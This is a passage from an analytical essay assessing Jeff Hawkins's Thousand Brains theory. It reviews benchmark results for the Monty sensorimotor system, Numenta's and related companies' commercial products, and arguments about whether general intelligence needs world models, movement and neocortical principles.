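Leadholm and colleagues used a standard set of 77 objects, including mugs, cutlery, boxes and tools, and placed each one alone in a simulator. Monty learned every object at 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. The researchers then tested Monty with the eye-like sensor and the hypothesis-testing policy.

| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in rotation |
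|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result for new rotations is the most impressive, because Monty had no training at those angles and random guessing would be right only about one time in 77. The noise was fairly mild. For instance, it shifted each sensed location by about 2 mm, which hardly changes the shape of a cracker box. For symmetrical objects, the researchers scored Monty on whichever of its tied rotations was closest to the true one. This could have hidden large errors, but they checked that the tied rotations produced almost the same shape.

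The drop to 73.1% shows that Monty had been using colour, though shape alone was enough for most objects. The evidence scores also suggest that shape dominates. When Monty explored ten of the objects, their patterns of evidence grouped them into cutlery, boxes and cups. The patterns for three cups without handles were more similar to one another than to the mug's, and the pattern for a yellow cup was very different from that for a yellow sugar box.

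Choosing movements to test hypotheses improved Monty's performance only slightly. A finger-like sensor that followed edges and ridges by a fixed rule identified 95.6% of objects at five new rotations with noise. Adding the hypothesis-testing policy raised this to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The gain in accuracy is about three more correct answers in 385 trials (77 objects at five rotations each). The policy may help more with objects that are harder to tell apart, such as a fork and a spoon touched at the handle.

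### Several sensors at once

Learning modules with different sensors can also vote. Suppose one module's leading hypothesis puts its sensor on the front of the mug at (0, 5, 4), and a second sensor is 7 cm to the right and 4 cm farther back. The first module adds that displacement and sends the vote "mug, at (7, 5, 0)". The second module raises the evidence for its own hypotheses near that point. Monty's votes therefore use the distance between the sensors, unlike the votes in Numenta's 2017 simulations. The modules rescale their votes to between −1 and 1, so that a module with more observations doesn't outweigh the rest.

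With more sensors, Monty needed significantly fewer steps and was about as accurate. Voting probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because in these tests an episode ended as soon as any two modules had reached an answer, regardless of how many modules there were. The second-fastest of eight modules will usually finish sooner than the slower of two, even if none of them communicate.

### Monty against vision transformers

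Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The networks received one 224 × 224 pixel image of each object at each training rotation, with colour and depth, on a black background. For most of these tests, Monty used the fixed camera without the hypothesis-testing policy, so that neither system could look behind an object.

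After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of the objects at new rotations, compared with about 30% for a network trained from scratch. After eight views Monty reached 88%, but its estimates of rotation were still off by 46° on average. A network pretrained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation. A network that saw each training image only once never did much better than chance.

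In another test, the systems learned the objects one at a time, without seeing earlier ones again. Monty's accuracy declined slightly as similar objects accumulated. The pre-trained network forgot the earlier objects because learning a new one changed the connection weights it used to recognise them. This weakness of standard training, known as catastrophic forgetting, would be a serious problem for an animal that discovers one kind of fruit at a time.

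*Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project's announcement of the work to its community, says that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more cautious, and says that its main purpose is not to argue that Monty is superior to all other learning systems. Several details of the comparison support the paper's caution.

- Monty has the geometry of three-dimensional space built in. When an object turns, Monty applies an exact formula for rotation. The network has to discover from 14 pictures how a turned object changes its appearance.
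- The two systems use depth differently. Monty's sensor module converts it into locations and surface orientations by a fixed calculation. The pre-trained network had learned only from colour photographs, and the researchers gave it a new depth channel that it had to learn to use from about a thousand images.
- Engineers normally train such networks on altered copies of each image, for example turned or recoloured. The researchers left this out to keep the training data the same for both systems, but Monty's built-in rotations do some of the same work.
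- Each object was alone. Monty didn't have to separate a mug from the plate behind it, and the networks couldn't benefit from having learned to deal with cluttered scenes.

The continual-learning result follows largely from how Monty stores objects. Each object has its own list of points, and in training the researchers say which list to use, so learning a bowl can't damage the model of a mug. Leadholm and colleagues anticipate the objection that Monty's memory keeps growing. They answer that Monty ended with about 4 million stored values against the network's 86 million, and that an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. That is a fair reply on size, but a network could also avoid much of the forgetting if it stopped changing its weights after pre-training and stored a separate record of each new object. Such a network would be harder for Monty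 to outperform.

### The cost of computing

The largest differences in the comparison are in computation. Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training Monty took about 528 million times fewer floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a processor carries out) than training the pre-trained network.

Most of that computation went into training on the photographs. The pre-trained network went through 14 million of them 90 times, or 1.26 billion image presentations. The network trained from scratch went through 77 × 14 images 75 times, or about 81,000 presentations. Its training took about 34,000 times as many operations as Monty's (the preprint misprints this figure, but its other figures imply it). By the same arithmetic, adapting the pre-trained network to the new objects, which took 25 passes, required roughly 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty.

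This difference is still enormous, and it is the fairer number for someone who can download a pretrained network. The 528 million figure comes from comparing a system trained on 77 objects with one whose training also covered about 21,000 categories of photograph.

Monty also compared favourably with the networks at recognition, especially when it could move around the object, but the number of operations it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. A thousand objects would take about 13 times as many operations as 77. The number barely changes for a network, because only its last layer has to grow. Leadholm and colleagues hope to slow Monty's growth by merging models that share parts. Fewer operations also don't guarantee a quick answer. In the forum thread *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*, a user who was testing the program on other datasets wanted recognition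 on the 77 objects to be at least 10 to 20 times faster.

### What Monty learns and what its engineers supply

Monty learns where points are on each object and what it sensed at each one. Its engineers supply nearly everything else, including three-dimensional space, the formulas for rotation and curvature, the scoring of evidence, and the rules for moving the sensor. In the published tests, they also supply the name and rotation of each training object. Monty has a procedure for learning without these labels, in which it starts a new model when no known object fits, but the paper didn't evaluate it.

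Hawkins could reply, consistently with his theory, that evolution built the cortical circuit in much the same way, and that only the models should have to be learned. But he also claims that the circuit can learn almost anything, and a system with solid geometry built in has an advantage at recognising solid objects that it wouldn't have with language. Under Chollet's measure, which takes prior knowledge into account, Monty's small number of training examples would count for less than it does in a direct comparison with a network.

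Much of the algorithm also has a precedent in robotics. A robot that has a map but doesn't know its position can estimate it with a particle filter. The filter spreads thousands of guesses about the position over the map, shifts each one by the robot's own movement, and favours those that fit what the robot senses. Monty does much the same thing, treating each object as a small map. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and cite work from 2014 in which a humanoid robot used a particle filter to identify objects in its hand. That system compared large images of the object from different viewpoints. Monty instead tracks a small sensor in three dimensions, infers rotations directly, and combines several sensors by voting.

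Robots can also build a map while working out where they are on it, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping. This is harder than what Monty did in these tests, because the researchers gave Monty each object's pose while it built its models, and it then located itself on models that were already complete.

The comparison with vision transformers shows that a program with explicit geometry can learn rigid objects from far less data than a network without it, but it doesn't show that the advantage comes from anything specific to the neocortex. To show that, researchers would have to compare Monty with a particle filter or another geometric method given the same depth patches and the same number of views. If the simpler method did as well, the advantage would come from the geometry, which roboticists were using long before Monty.

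### Objects that move

The tested version of Monty assumes that objects stay still. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, extended it to rigid objects in flight. Goria works outside the project and had to connect Monty to a different simulator, so the paper is also a partly independent check on the original results. In that simulator, the unmodified program identified the object in 220 of 231 presentations (95%) of the 77 objects at known rotations, somewhat below the 98.3% in the project's own benchmark. With random rotations and noise, its accuracy was about 87%.

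The extension is for objects that look and feel the same but move differently, such as a full bottle and an empty one. Goria made four outwardly identical boxes, each with a heavy sphere hidden in a different place, which shifts the centre of mass and changes how the box tumbles. The extended Monty has the equations of motion for rigid bodies built in, and it estimates each box's distribution of mass from eight practice throws. Each hypothesis about the box's identity and orientation then implies a particular flight. Hypotheses that fit the observed flight badly lose evidence, just as they would if the sensor found nothing where the handle should be.

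In each of 144 trials, the system sensed an unidentified box at 40 points, then watched three throws, sensing the box at 20 more points after each one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| System | Correct box | Correct box and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Monty | 25% | 9% |
| Separate physics program that reads Monty's hypotheses once | 68% | 58% |
| Physics inside Monty | 79% | 70% |
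| Separate physics program that reads them after every throw | 84% | 78% |

The physics helped a great deal, but it didn't have to be inside Monty. The separate program did at least as well once it could reread the hypotheses after each throw, and it needed only about 240 simulated flights per trial, compared with 50,000 for the built-in physics. Results were similar in tests on disguised versions of seven household objects, where the built-in physics scored 78% and the separate program that reread the hypotheses scored 77%. Goria therefore attributes the benefit to applying the evidence from motion to the hypotheses as sensing revises them. This is a useful result about Monty's design, but it gives no special support to the idea that each column should contain its own physics.

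Goria also tested whether the system could discover that several different objects shared one surface. It received 40 unlabelled episodes of five throws each, using the four boxes. In all three runs it identified four kinds of box. At first it assigned many episodes to the wrong kind, but it corrected them all when it went back over its stored records. The method failed on household shapes. Given four versions of a mustard bottle, it identified nine, because the hidden weights barely changed how the bottle flew.

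Unlike the original, this version of Monty has an internal model that predicts what will happen next. Goria supplied the laws of motion, and Monty estimates only the numbers that differ between objects. This is not a forward model of Monty's own actions, because the simulator throws the objects.

The work also suggests a test for neuroscientists. If cortical columns track locations on moving objects, the signal that updates those locations should depend on how far the sensor is from the object's axis of rotation. When an object spins, a sensor near its edge moves over the surface much faster than one near the axis. For a box turning at 8 radians per second, a sensor 4 cm from the axis moves about 0.3 metres per second faster than one at the axis.

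### Parts, letters and robots

The 2025 experiments didn't test whether Monty can learn objects made of other objects, an ability Hawkins's theory attributes to hierarchy. The project has since made a first set of objects to test this. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects*, the set puts logos on things like mugs and bowls, so that Monty can learn the logo and the mug separately and then has to disentangle them. The project has yet to make more complex sets, which would test whole scenes. The Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026) records that in January 2026 the team was debating whether to write a paper on this work or spend the time on development.

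Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* describes Monty's ability to generalise on it as "not great". Monty stores a letter as one rigid shape, but the letter's proportions can vary considerably between writers. The team expects better results once one learning module represents the strokes and another represents their arrangement.

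In the forum thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, an undergraduate reported that Monty identified upright letters correctly but misclassified almost all the rotated ones, even with a full search of possible rotations. This is one user's result, and a mistake in the set-up could explain it. Otherwise, Monty's skill with rotated solid objects doesn't carry over to flat ones.

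Progress in 2026 has been mostly in the software. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists a working connection to MuJoCo (a simulator that roboticists often use), a prototype sensor module for two-dimensional input, and improvements to compositional models. It also lists "burst sampling", a change to how Monty handles surprises. As Goria describes it, Monty now tracks how quickly each hypothesis gains evidence and deletes those that stop gaining it. When even the best hypothesis stops gaining evidence, Monty generates new ones for a few steps. This should help when the sensor slides from one object to another, because evidence for a mug no longer applies once the sensor is on a plate.

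The project's retrospective, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), lists real-world tests, a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound among its milestones. But all the accuracy figures from Leadholm and colleagues and from Goria come from simulation, where the program receives the sensor's exact position unless the experimenter adds noise. A physical robot has to estimate that position, and its errors add up as it moves, much like those of a fly turning in the dark.

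Even within object recognition, the published tests were limited. They used the same 77 objects that Monty had learned, so "generalisation" meant recognising those objects at new angles and in new colours. Monty never had to identify an unfamiliar mug as a mug, find an object in clutter or recognise one that bends. It also never used its models to move or alter an object, for example by picking up a mug or opening a drawer. Leadholm and colleagues list moving objects, compositional objects and actions that alter the world as work they had not yet done.

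Clay and colleagues present Monty as the start of an alternative form of AI that could handle diverse real-world settings. In the December 2025 session *Meet Monty 2026*, viewers asked the team how and when Monty would acquire language, planning and abstract thought. So far, Monty's reference frames represent the surfaces of solid objects, and nobody has demonstrated a version in which they represent word meanings or the steps of a plan.

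## What have companies built on the theory?

The companies that grew out of Hawkins's work have mostly sold the parts of it that don't involve movement, such as memory for sequences and networks in which few neurons are active at once. Their commercial results are therefore weak evidence for or against his central claim, that cortical columns learn objects by tracking a moving sensor.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins founded Palm Computing, which made the PalmPilot handheld computer, in 1992 and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the neocortex. His partners at Numenta were Donna Dubinsky, a colleague from Palm, and Dileep George, then a graduate student at Stanford.

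### Alarms from a sequence memory

In March 2007 Numenta released its first software, the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC), to researchers, as the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha noted in *"Research Release" of Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing* (2007). It used George's model, in which a hierarchy of regions computed the most probable cause of an image. Around 2010 Numenta replaced this model with the sequence memory that distinguishes the E in one tune from the E in another. The company then built Grok, which monitored streams of numbers, such as the load on a server, and raised an alarm when their pattern changed.

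The detector first measures how badly the network predicted the latest input:

error = 1 − (active minicolumns the network expected ÷ all active minicolumns)

If 40 minicolumns become active and the network had predicted 36 of them, the error is 0.1. The network constantly makes errors on some noisy streams, so the detector also compares the recent average error with its usual level. Suppose the error normally averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A recent average of 0.35 is five standard deviations too high. If the errors followed a bell curve, that would happen by chance less than once in a million times, so the detector raises an alarm. On a steadier stream, a much smaller rise would trigger one.

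Grok applied Hawkins's ideas about prediction. Its network learned continuously, without labeled examples of faults. But it didn't need reference frames, because a server's load arrives as a series of numbers and there is no sensor to move.

### Numenta's benchmark and its critics

Alexander Lavin and Subutai Ahmad of Numenta published the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark in 2015 to compare anomaly detectors. It contains 58 data series, including server measurements, readings from industrial machines and the number of taxi passengers in New York. A detector has to process each series in order, without looking ahead. Lavin and Ahmad put a window around each labelled anomaly. An alarm at the start of the window earns almost a full point, one in the middle about 0.85, and one at the end nothing. A detector loses points for false alarms and missed anomalies.

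On Numenta's own test, the company's detector scored 64.7 out of 100, ahead of Twitter's at 47.1 and Etsy's at 35.7. In a 2017 paper, Ahmad and colleagues reported an improved score of 70.1. An entry by an outside programmer, Mikhail Smirnov, scored 69.9, and a simple method that flags values far from the recent average scored 39.6. Numenta's detector was therefore competitive, at least on this test.

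Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticized that standard in 2021, along with several other popular benchmarks. They argued that many of the labelled anomalies were so obvious that a single line of code could find them, and that some of the labels were wrong. Numenta's taxi series has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events, such as Labor Day, that deserved a label just as much. A detector that correctly flagged the unusual traffic on Labor Day would have lost points.

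The windows are also wide, together covering a tenth of each series. The taxi series has 10,320 half-hour readings and five anomalies, so each window spans about 206 readings, or a little over four days. Because the window is centred on the anomaly, an alarm almost two days before Christmas would score higher than one on Christmas Day. Lavin and Ahmad wanted to reward early warnings, which makes sense for a slowly failing machine but less sense for a holiday, when an alarm two days early may be a false alarm that happened to fall inside the window.

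Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon these benchmarks. With faulty labels, a lead of a few points is poor evidence of a better method, and even a large lead would have supported only the sequence memory. The same labels affected every competitor, so the criticism doesn't show that Numenta's detector was bad. Numenta licensed Grok to Avik Partners in 2015 and returned its focus to research.

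### Sparse networks and the second NuPIC

Numenta took its next commercial idea from the sparse activity of the neocortex, which Burger, Ahmad and Fusi discuss in the March 2026 podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* About 1% of neocortical neurons are active at any moment, and about 1% of the possible connections between them exist, so only about one in 10,000 of the possible signals is in use.

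In an ordinary artificial network where 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, the computer does a million multiplications, one for each connection. If 90% of the connections are zero and 90% of the units are silent, only 10,000 of those multiplications can affect the result. It is hard to save time by skipping the rest, because processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and checking which numbers to skip can take longer than multiplying them. Numenta's engineers chose where the zeros went so that several sparse sets of connections fitted together into one full block. In 2021 Kevin Hunter, Lawrence Spracklen and Ahmad reported that this made a network up to 100 times faster on a reprogrammable chip.

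Numenta then applied its methods to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In January 2023 it announced that it had made BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 123 times faster on Intel processors. That September it launched a commercial product that ran language models on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI companies use. The product reused the name NuPIC but had little in common with the 2007 software. According to GamesBeat's *Numenta launches brain-based NuPIC to make AI processing up to 100 times*, Ahmad, then the chief executive, said that CPUs were easier to program flexibly, and the aim was to reduce the cost of running language models.

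Intel's *Numenta Delivers Powerful Inference Performance* compares Numenta's optimised version of BERT-Large on an Intel CPU with the standard version on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. The CPU was nine times as fast when the GPU processed eight texts at once. Since the two machines ran different versions of the model, the result reflects differences in both software and hardware. Intel later reported an advantage of up to 17 times, but acknowledged that GPUs need larger batches to perform at their best. It also reported that NuPIC on newer CPUs was more than 100 times as fast as previous-generation CPUs. The older CPUs lacked the newer ones' circuits for matrix arithmetic, so some of that improvement came from Intel's hardware.

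NuPIC needed very little of Hawkins's theory. Intel says it makes "minimal changes" to the transformer's structure. The model still learned from a fixed collection of text, by passing errors back through the whole network. It had no sensor, no reference frames and no columns that voted. Numenta's *Supercharged AI Inference on Modern CPUs* (2023), a set of slides from a chip conference, places continual learning, one of the theory's main selling points, in the future of AI. Numenta nevertheless promoted the product as part of "a roadmap to truly intelligent systems".

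Sparsity doesn't depend on the theory either. Yann LeCun and colleagues were removing unneeded connections from artificial networks by 1990. Numenta's engineers may have got the idea from the brain, but Neural Magic, a company that came out of MIT, built a similar product without a theory of the neocortex. It sold software for running sparse networks on CPUs, and Red Hat agreed to buy the company in November 2024.

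When Numenta released NuPIC 2.0 in May 2024, Ahmad asked, "Why would anyone want to deploy GPUs anymore?" Most AI companies kept using GPUs, and NuPIC has only a modest place in the market. That doesn't count against the theory, because even if NuPIC had taken over the market, its success would have shown that its arithmetic was efficient and almost nothing about how people recognise a cup.

Numenta was still in business in 2026, with a narrower purpose than in 2005. Ahmad, by then its chief technology officer, said in the March podcast that the company was working on making AI more efficient. He also said of the attempt to understand the brain that "none of us thought it would take as long as it did". Work on a machine based on the full theory had already moved to a separate organisation.

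### Vicarious

Dileep George left Numenta and started Vicarious in 2010 with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. Its investors later included Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The company's best-known result was a program that solved text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines. George and colleagues described the program in *Science* in 2017 as a Recursive Cortical Network.

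The network represents a letter's outline separately from its colour and texture, so an "A" made of stripes is still an "A". Small pieces of contour combine into longer ones and then into letters. Sideways connections keep neighbouring pieces joined, so the outline can bend without breaking. When the program reads a CAPTCHA, signals travel up this hierarchy to suggest possible letters, then back down to check how well each letter accounts for the contours in the image. If an "m" accounts for some strokes better than an "r" beside an "n", the program assigns the strokes to the "m" and drops the other two letters.

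The network solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Security researchers considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could solve 1%. For reCAPTCHA, the network had learned from about five clean examples of each character. A conventional deep network could do better on the puzzles it was trained for, but it needed about 50,000 times as many training examples and was fragile. When the researchers spaced the letters 15% farther apart, a change that people would barely notice, the conventional network's accuracy fell to 38.4%, and at 25% it fell to 7%.

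This is good evidence that built-in assumptions about shape can replace a great deal of training data, as Monty's results with household objects also suggest. George's network is closer to the hierarchy of *On Intelligence* than to Hawkins's later ideas, because it processes still images without moving a sensor and its lower levels represent pieces of contour rather than whole objects. If the network's success were evidence about the brain, it would support the standard hierarchy that Hawkins now rejects.

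Vicarious built its business on warehouse robots rather than CAPTCHAs, renting customers machines that picked and packed goods. In 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put into it. The robotics business went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, while George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind. The low price may reflect the difficulty of making money from warehouse robots, which have to be reliable and cheap as well as clever, and it doesn't undermine the CAPTCHA results.

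### Cortical.io

Cortical.io, founded in 2011, applied sparse patterns to language. Its method, semantic folding, represents a word as a grid of thousands of points, with only a small fraction switched on. Each point stands for a type of context in which the word occurs, so words with related meanings share points. If "dog" and "wolf" each have 300 points switched on and share 120, while "dog" and "invoice" share 5, a program can identify the pair closer in meaning by counting shared points.

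Cortical.io announced a partnership with Numenta in 2015. It has since sold software that extracts information from insurance documents and sorts emails, and by 2025 it was adapting the method to radar and other sensor data, according to *Cortical.io Announces Reappointment of Founder-CEO Amid Launch of New Product Line* (2025). In that announcement, the company claims that its method uses far less computing power than large language models, but gives no measurements. Points in Cortical.io's grid have locations, but the software doesn't reach them through movement, so even large profits would be evidence only that sparse representations are useful.

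### The Thousand Brains Project

Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project to build the sensorimotor system that its products had left out. The Gates Foundation agreed to contribute at least $2.69 million over two years, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2024. That November, Numenta released the project's software publicly, describing it as "early research code". Ahmad also called the technology "still early" in Nellis's Reuters story about the release, *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*.

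The project became an independent non-profit in January 2025, with Viviane Clay as executive director and seven full-time employees. Hawkins became an adviser and joined its board while staying on Numenta's. He explained the split as a division of work, with Numenta using what it had learned from neuroscience to improve deep learning and the project building "an entirely new form of AI". Numenta promised not to enforce its patents on the approach, and the code's MIT licence allows commercial use, so a business could build on Monty without paying either organisation.

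This arrangement suits long-term research better than a company that has to find customers every few years. Grok and NuPIC never tested the sensorimotor theory, but Monty uses movement and reference frames, so poor results can no longer be excused on that ground. Outsiders such as Goria can also run Monty and publish what they find. The project has no product sales that could be mistaken for evidence, so its case depends on experiments like the ones with household objects.

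### Insect brains and a search for the core algorithm

Opteran, a University of Sheffield spin-off, builds navigation software based on studies of insect brains, especially the honeybee's. Its founders had modelled how bees use the motion of the scene across their eyes to judge speed and avoid obstacles. In an early demonstration, its drone, which weighed less than 250 grams, avoided obstacles using fewer than 10,000 pixels from one panoramic camera. The company later worked with makers of warehouse vehicles, and Airbus tested its software for use on Mars rovers.

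Much of the circuitry that insects use to detect motion and steer is inherited, so Opteran's engineers can copy a finished solution to a problem that robots share with bees. They don't have to copy the process that would let an animal learn about something new. This makes commercial sense, but it also means we can learn little about general intelligence from Opteran's approach. A successful Opteran robot shows that a machine can navigate without neocortical principles. Hawkins can accept that, because his claim is about machines that can learn almost anything.

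Flourish's aims are much closer to Hawkins's, although it doesn't descend from his companies. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped to create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. They want to find the brain's core algorithm and use it to build AI that needs much less energy. Catalio Capital's *Joshua T. Vogelstein, Ph.D* lists Vogelstein as another founder of Flourish. He is a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins who co-founded a project to share maps of brain wiring. In April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks with investors. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which summarises a Wired article of 4 June, reports that Flourish has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos.

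Flourish points out that a GPU for data centres uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. This comparison leaves out how much work each does, so it doesn't show how much energy a brain-like program would save on a particular task. The company plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, which will have electron microscopes and focus on cortical columns, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. In the meantime, it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices.

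The investment is about 190 times the reported Gates grant to Hawkins's project. Its size shows that some wealthy people think engineers may still have something to learn from the neocortex, but neither sum is evidence about how the neocortex works. The laboratory could produce such evidence even if the company never sold anything. If its researchers used electron microscopes to find the same detailed wiring in areas for vision, touch and planning, that would support Mountcastle's proposal of a common circuit. However, electron microscopes examine dead tissue, so they can't show the circuit at work.

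## Do intelligent machines need neocortical principles?

No company has sold a machine based on the full theory, so Hawkins's case about machines still rests on an argument, which has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system needs a learned model of the world.
2. To learn such a model, it has to move its sensors, store what it finds in reference frames, and go on learning.
3. Deep networks do none of this.
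4. Deep networks are therefore not generally intelligent, and making them larger won't change that.

In *A thousand brains*, a review paper with the same title as Hawkins's book, Hole and Ahmad (2021) argued at length that intelligent machines need neocortical principles. They called most deep learning greedy because it needs huge training sets, brittle because small changes in a situation can make it fail, rigid because it stops learning after training, and opaque. Their example was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses without a redesign. They also argued from history that six decades of limited progress suggested few routes lead to general AI, so researchers should follow the one known example, the brain, and treat its biology as a strict requirement. Progress since 2021 has badly weakened the argument from history, and the premises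 need to be tested separately.

### Must a general agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different long tasks must represent its surroundings, even if it keeps looking at them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that looking was enough, because the world is its own best model.

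Their proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Its competence is given by n, the largest number of sub-goals it can handle, and δ, how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. An agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. A world model is a probabilistic forward model, an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

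The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to return to the door and push it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a good agent bets on that. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees only where the robot switches can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range is only about one percentage point wide. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can extract the whole model.

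An imperfect agent switches less precisely, but the error still has a limit:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one gives about the same error if n is 1,001. An agent that pursues goals that take many steps must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that looks just one step ahead, which is why an agent with only immediate goals, such as a thermostat, can do its job perfectly without a model.

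The assumptions are strict, but the result seems to hold even when some of them aren't met. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the team's agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on δ, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

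The theorem strongly supports Hawkins's first premise but doesn't support his second. The proof depends only on what an agent chooses, so it applies equally to a crow, a transformer or a machine with cortical columns. It doesn't require a body, because a "state" could be a position in a chess game. It guarantees a model only in the sense that the agent's choices contain the information. The agent may never use that information to plan, and even an enormous table of good choices would count as having a model. The theorem also doesn't show that any existing system is general enough to meet its conditions.

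### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can predict very well without learning the law behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. To test which assumptions it had learned, they gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate towards the correct gravitational forces. This one predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the force law the researchers recovered from it was nonsense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure occurred even with a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and 20 billion units of training data.

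The finding doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires only correct probabilities about what happens next. The finding also relies on a standard that many brains would fail. An electric fish, for example, learns to cancel its own pulse without learning any physics. But meeting that standard matters for generality, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better when retrained for new tasks in the same world.

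Hawkins can fairly take this as evidence that accurate predictions may hide a narrow model. It is weaker evidence that cortical columns are the solution. The subtitle of *From Kepler to Newton*, "Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers", means that built-in assumptions steer what an ordinary transformer learns. Engineers can add such assumptions without copying a brain.

### Does the learner have to move?

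On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof, along with a more general result.

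Claude has no body, so a machine evidently doesn't need to explore the world with sensors to contribute to mathematics at the highest level. It is less clear how much Claude contributed on its own. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

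Hawkins holds that mathematicians also move, through abstract spaces in which mathematical operations take the place of physical movements. But if the steps of a proof count as movement, a language model moves too, and the third premise fails. The second premise fails, at least for mathematics, if only physical movement counts. His best reply is that Claude learned from text by people who had bodies, and so inherited models they had built through movement. That may well be true, but it would mean that the people who wrote the text had to move, not the machine that learned from it.

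Mathematics is only one domain, however, and general intelligence requires many. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. In METR's original results, that length doubled about every four months. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a task length measured as ten hours could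 be anything from about 4 to 23.

Longer tasks usually involve more dependent steps, and according to the theorem, an agent can't succeed at long tasks without a model. But these tasks are largely about software, so at most they show a good model of software. The AI models were weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

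Controlling a body is a harder test for a system that learned mostly from text and pictures. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports tests of language models controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

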